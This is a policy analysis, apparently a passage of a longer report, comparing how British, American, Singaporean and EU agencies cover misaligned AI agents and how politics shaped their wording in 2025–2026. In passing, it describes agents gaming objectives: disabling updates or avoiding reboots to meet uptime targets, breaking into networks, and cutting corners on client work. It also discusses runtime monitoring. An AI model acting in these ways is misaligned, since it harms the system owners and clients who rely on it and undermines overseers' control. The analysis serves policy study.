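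In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reports that Britain's institute announced the change and took over as coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* presents the change, confirmed at a meeting in San Diego, as one of mandate as well as name. In a release from the technology ministry, DSIT, the British institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, said the focus would be on helping partners develop "rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI".

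One month after the new name was announced, CAISI, the American member, published its clause on misaligned objectives, so the renaming evidently did not mean that members had lost interest in the subject.

The network's later work is about measurement methods. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* introduces a list of agreed practices and open questions for measuring AI capabilities. In July 2026 the network issued a guide to the automated evaluation of language models, *Best Practice* (2026). Members also discussed the difficulties of evaluating agents when they met in Seoul that summer. This work should make tests more reliable, including tests for specification gaming, but guidance on measurement does not give a cyber agency the list of failures it needs to decide which risks to cover.

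Ties to an institute have mattered most when the institute told an agency about a real incident. The NCSC issued its warning and practical advice in August 2026, soon after the incident in the British institute's own tests. Several developers had reported incidents by then, so the NCSC might have acted anyway. But the institute gave it a detailed case from within government, and ENISA had nothing comparable.

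### Does politics decide coverage?

The differences in coverage do not follow political climate, which would predict the narrowest texts in the United States and the broadest in Singapore. The Trump administration removed "safety" from its institute's name, while Singapore's government kept the word and openly supports AI safety research. Yet an American agency named misaligned objectives in January 2026, while Singapore's cyber agency wrote that its advice did not specifically address AI safety.

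Even within the US, NIST's guidance changed in the opposite direction from what one would expect from the politics of the day. NIST dropped misaligned goals from its guidance under President Biden and brought them back under President Trump.

Politics is much easier to see in the reasons agencies give than in their advice. CAISI warned in its request, as quoted by MeriTalk, that unchecked risks could "curb adoption of the latest AI innovations", and NIST's announcement said that security challenges "hinder adoption today". When CISA released the joint guidance, its acting director, Nick Andersen, tied the agency's work to "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America", according to Shadow AI Watch. Under Biden, officials might have justified the guidance as protection of the public, but they would still have recommended restricting the agent's permissions.

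However, politics has changed coverage of other subjects. Britain's institute stopped working on bias when it changed its name. It probably kept working on misaligned agents because officials could describe them as a security problem. An agent that disables updates leaves a server open to intruders, and an agent that breaks into a stranger's network looks much like a hacker. An unfair recruitment model is harder to present this way. The security label gives only partial protection because it applies most easily to agents that damage computers. CAISI's condition had the same limit, so it did not cover the million-dollar contract renewal.

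### The United States from June to December 2026

The biggest change to US agencies' remits came on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It makes the Treasury, NSA and CISA responsible for the secure deployment of frontier models, in consultation with NIST and others. The agencies had until 1 August to develop a classified benchmarking process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

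Axios reported that the order gives no role to CAISI, although it had been testing models since the Biden years. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the new process might still build on CAISI's evaluations. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, asked who in government would be responsible for testing and urged Congress to set testing standards and a clear leadership structure.

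What the tests measure matters here as much as who runs them. The order's benchmark measures "advanced cyber capabilities", but whether an agent avoids a reboot depends on its propensities, which a capability test does not necessarily measure.

The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reports that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments until the order was in place. It had still not resumed publishing by November, when ABC News found that it had no permanent leader. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

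On 29 September, Trump and executives of six AI companies signed a two-page accord at the White House. Under it, each company should run internal controls, have an internal team check them, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The internal controls are the part that matters for misaligned agents, because they include monitoring the models' alignment and ensuring that the models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

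The president signed a text that covers model-initiated misbehaviour. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the signatories' belief that the controls are "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". So the administration's preference for "security" over "safety" did not last, at least once models had broken into real organisations.

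The accord leaves the work to the companies, though, and no agency has to check it. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. It applies to firms that train and deploy the most advanced models, so the owner of a rented server agent gets, at most, a better-behaved model.

On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). This is a clear case of politics shaping wording, but the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that not all agencies have adopted the new term. In early December, Trump defended the term as more accurate, but added that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and called for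 a little care.

The task force, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force, followed on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) names three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Its job is to coordinate the federal effort and to consult companies, operators of critical infrastructure, public interest groups and religious organisations.

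None of this transfers a duty from one agency to another. An intelligence chief leading the group may push its attention towards foreign states and other attackers, but its announced tasks don't limit it to them. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. If he does, the companies could do some of the work that would otherwise fall to CAISI, without any change in CAISI's formal remit.

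Influence over the renamed CAISI has changed more than its remit has. According to ABC News, its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This could affect which findings the centre pursues and whether the public sees them.

Politics has not visibly narrowed what agencies say about agents. NIST, NSA and CISA published their definition of a control incident in October, shortly after the accord and the renaming order, and dropped CAISI's condition that the behaviour must threaten information security. The summer's incidents had also alarmed the White House, so political support may even have helped. The record for this period therefore fits the view that politics shapes wording and justification more than coverage. Politics also decides how much testing the government can afford and how much of that testing is made public.

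### Dates, document types and borrowed words

In one respect, the date a text was written explains the differences better than politics does. Three bodies broadened their texts while their legal basis stayed the same. The NCSC covered hijacking in December 2025 and unintended behaviour in August 2026. CAISI tested only against attackers in January 2025, added uncompromised models a year later, and then helped to write the October practices. Australia's agency avoided the term "specification gaming" in its July notice but used it in August.

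The summer's incidents explain some of the differences, but not CAISI's clause, which predates them by half a year. Publication dates don't explain the agencies' different starting positions either. The two oldest documents in the table, the British research agenda and the EU code, already named the risk in 2025. CSA finished its addendum after the joint guidance appeared but kept its old scope statement. ENISA still spoke mainly about attackers in the autumn, after newspapers had reported the incidents.

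The type of document accounts for many of the differences between columns. A request for information contains no controls because its purpose is to collect proposals for them, and a code has to define its risks carefully because its signatories will be held to the definitions. But agencies do not always name risks more freely in documents that commit nobody. CAISI attached a condition to the clause in its request, while the EU code, which imposes real work on its signatories, has one of the widest definitions.

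The source of each agency's wording may explain the differences better. Independent experts, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted the EU code. CSA took its entry on misaligned and deceptive agents from OWASP, and the British agenda came from an institute that employs AI researchers. CAISI uses terms from the same research field. In these four cases, people outside conventional government cyber security appear to have provided the language for misaligned objectives. Neither ENISA's view nor the NCSC's December 2025 post contains a passage borrowed in this way. This would explain why CSA's threat list is wider than both its scope statement and its worked example, since CSA adopted a list that others had already widened and wrote the rest itself.

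The explanation is incomplete. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA Releases An Addendum To Support System Owners* credits industry, government and international partners with helping to develop the addendum, so more than one of them could have pressed for the entry. The joint guidance is even harder to trace because none of its passages has a named author.

Agencies also cover a wider range of risks when they write together. CISA has put its name to two joint documents that mention the risk of AI agents misbehaving without an attacker, but its own publications focus on attackers.

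### What analysts make of the move from safety to security

Critics of the move fear that a security agency will ignore harm that has no attacker. British objections in 2025 centred on bias, while the worry in the United States is now more about independence. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in these posts. Other critics in the same report fear the centre might soften its findings to suit the technology industry.

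The other side argues that a government that would otherwise neglect this work will support it as part of security. According to the Associated Press, some people think closeness to Trump could bring the American centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Focusing on security can also be a practical way to improve reliability, which covers agents that fail without an attacker. The America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, from a think tank close to Trump, calls for security standards for developers and for institutions that use agents, and for research on making AI reliable.

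The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a reply to CAISI's request, combines the two concerns in a similar way. It proposes a framework for differential access to AI's cyber capabilities, which is largely about who gets to use powerful tools, and a technical system for monitoring agents as they run, intervening when necessary and reporting incidents. Such a system can block an agent's change to update settings whether an attacker's email or an uptime target prompted it.

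Readers outside the security profession have also learned of the wider risk from security guidance. The commentary site Haunted Lighthouse (2026) applied the joint guidance's uptime example to professional services, where a firm might tell an agent to maximise the number of matters it completes. That agent could cut corners on client work without touching the firm's security settings. The consequences would be professional and legal, although cyber agencies had described the failure.

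The critics' fear has not come true for agents that misbehave without an attacker. The British and American institutes both kept working on the subject after "safety" was dropped from their names, and the cyber agencies took it up later. The critics have a stronger case on bias and on the American centre's silence, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn how often models misbehave.

### How much ten documents can settle

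The ten documents are not independent decisions. The NCSC contributed to three of them, and CISA and NSA to two. The five countries share intelligence, and their documents appear to share some passages. One well-placed official who cared about specification gaming could have influenced several rows of the table.

The explanations also overlap. CAISI is a former safety institute, part of a standards body and an agency under Trump, so its clause could reflect any of these. With only four jurisdictions, no comparison can separate all the explanations. Some grades depend on judgement. ENISA's grade of "effect" rests on one passage about faulty patches, and a stricter reader could mark its threat list "excluded", which would further widen the gap with the AI Office.

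Drafting records would help most, but the agencies have not published them. Outsiders can read many of the replies to CAISI's request and some of those to CSA's consultation, but not the internal drafts or the reasons for changes. In Federal Register (2026), for example, CAISI ties its clause on misaligned objectives to confidentiality, availability and integrity. Staff may have added these three properties out of habit, since NIST has used them for decades, or so that a risk associated with AI safety would pass political review as a security matter. The first would be evidence for mandate and the second for politics, but the published text is consistent with both.
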